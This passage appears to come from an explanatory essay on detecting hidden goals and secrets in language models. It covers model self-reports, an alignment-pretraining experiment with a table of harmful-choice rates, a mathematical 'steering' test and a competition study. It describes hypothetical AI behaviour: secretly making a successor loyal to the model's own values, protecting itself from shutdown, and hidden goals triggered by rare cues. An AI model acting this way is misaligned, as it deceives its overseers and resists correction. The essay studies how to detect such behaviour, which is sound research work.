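Another approach is to train a model to describe its own hidden behaviour. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) used this approach to detect all seven behaviours it tested in a 14-billion-parameter model, but the method needs the model's fine-tuning data. An earlier method that doesn't need this data failed completely on some of the behaviours, and more than 95 percent of its reports in those cases described a behaviour that the model didn't have. A fluent self-report is therefore weak evidence unless the investigator knows how often the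 method produces false ones.

All these secrets were small, and the researchers trained each one into a model in a single round of training on examples. In an earlier draft of the study by Cywiński and colleagues, the internal methods looked unrealistically good at finding the secret word because the training data for that model contained no unrelated conversations. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) proposes Chinese models censored by their developers as a more natural test. The planted secrets were also facts rather than goals. A model could withhold the user's gender because it learned to refuse that question, without having any purpose in refusing.

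### Goals or training documents

Some text that sounds like a goal may come from what people have written about AI, including novels about rogue machines and research papers on how AI systems might deceive their developers.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training base models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the material about AI. They removed most of that material for one model and gave two others extra documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly. The models then answered questions in which an AI assistant could take an acceptable action or a harmful one, such as secretly making its successor loyal to its own values. The extra documents described situations similar to those in 2,671 questions drawn from articles, but did not cover another 1,503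 drawn from textbooks.

| Training text | Harmful choice, article questions | Harmful choice, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 40 to 6 percent is better evidence than the headline fall from 45 to 9 percent, because it shows that the effect spread to scenarios without matching documents. For the headline result, the training data included thousands of documents about each scenario. The documents about badly behaved AI did not have this wider effect. Some of the influence remained after post-training. With a prompt that told the assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the harmful action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model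 trained on documents about well-behaved AI.

A base model of this size therefore normally puts substantial probability on a harmful choice, even if nobody trained it towards a harmful goal. Finding 45 percent in one such model would reveal something about its training text, but it would be little evidence for or against a hidden goal unless models with such a goal typically scored much higher or lower.

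The harmful choices could still reflect a goal. The experiment identifies a cause of these choices, but a goal could have the same cause, since people also acquire aims from what they read. An assistant that learned from stories to protect itself from being switched off might do so consistently, and that would be no less worrying because it came from stories. Multiple-choice questions can't distinguish a model that predicts what an AI character would choose from one that acts on the choice.

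### Steering away from good prediction

One proposed test for a goal checks whether a model's probabilities deviate from good prediction in ways that favor that goal. A model that wanted money would give some tokens more probability than good prediction justifies, and those tokens would tend to lead to money in many contexts. The sentence "I want money" is weak evidence of a goal, because a good predictor also writes it when the context makes it likely, for example in a story about a greedy robot.

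To state this more exactly, let p(v) be a good predictor's probability for the next token v, and q(v) the model's. Let G(v) be the chance that some outcome follows if v comes next. The model's steering towards the outcome in that context is

S = Σ_v q(v) G(v) − Σ_v p(v) G(v)

Suppose the next word is either "sign" or "wait", and the outcome has a probability of 0.3 after "sign" and 0.1 after "wait". If the predictor gives each word 0.5, the outcome has a probability of 0.20. If the model gives "sign" 0.6 and "wait" 0.4, the probability is 0.22, so S is 0.22 − 0.20 = 0.02.

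A single shift of this size is not evidence of a hidden goal or secret, because every model makes errors. But errors unrelated to the outcome should average out over many contexts. If S varies between contexts with a standard deviation of 0.05, its average over 1,000 independent contexts has a standard error of 0.0016. An average of 0.02 would then be more than twelve standard errors from zero, even if no single distribution or output looked suspicious.

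If a model balances the outcome against staying close to the predictor, the best compromise has a simple form:

ln q(v) − ln p(v) = G(v) / β − constant

where a larger β means that staying close to the predictor matters more. The left side is the kind of difference that Diff Mining computes. Diff Mining asks which tokens rise most often, while the steering test asks whether the tokens that rise are the ones that bring about the same outcome. A model with a goal might raise "sign" in one context and "wait" in another, and a count of tokens could miss the pattern.

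The test is hard to carry out. The investigator has to guess the outcome, estimate G for each token, and find a predictor good enough to serve as p. Assistants are harder still to test because developers train them to depart from text prediction. An assistant steers towards helpful answers and refusals in nearly every context, so the investigator would have to separate an unwanted aim from the intended ones. A goal that becomes active only after a rare cue would not affect the probabilities in the contexts tested.

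A model can also pass and still be dangerous. If the context describes a scheming character, a perfect predictor writes what that character would do. S is then zero because the good predictor does the same. The character's plan could still harm anyone who connected the output to real accounts or machines.

Zhou and Ackerman's competition experiment was a rough version of this test. It tested whether a model's work changed in the direction that would bring about an outcome. The work did not change in response to the models' own rankings, but it did change when the outcome was generally harmful. When winning would fund something harmful, judges preferred the work only 40.5 percent of the time over work from a competition with no sponsor, even after the researchers removed refusals. Either the models were steering away from the harmful outcome, or the mention of harm made their writing worse.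 To separate these explanations, researchers could promise that the harmful project would receive money only if the model lost. A model that was steering away from harm should then write better than usual.
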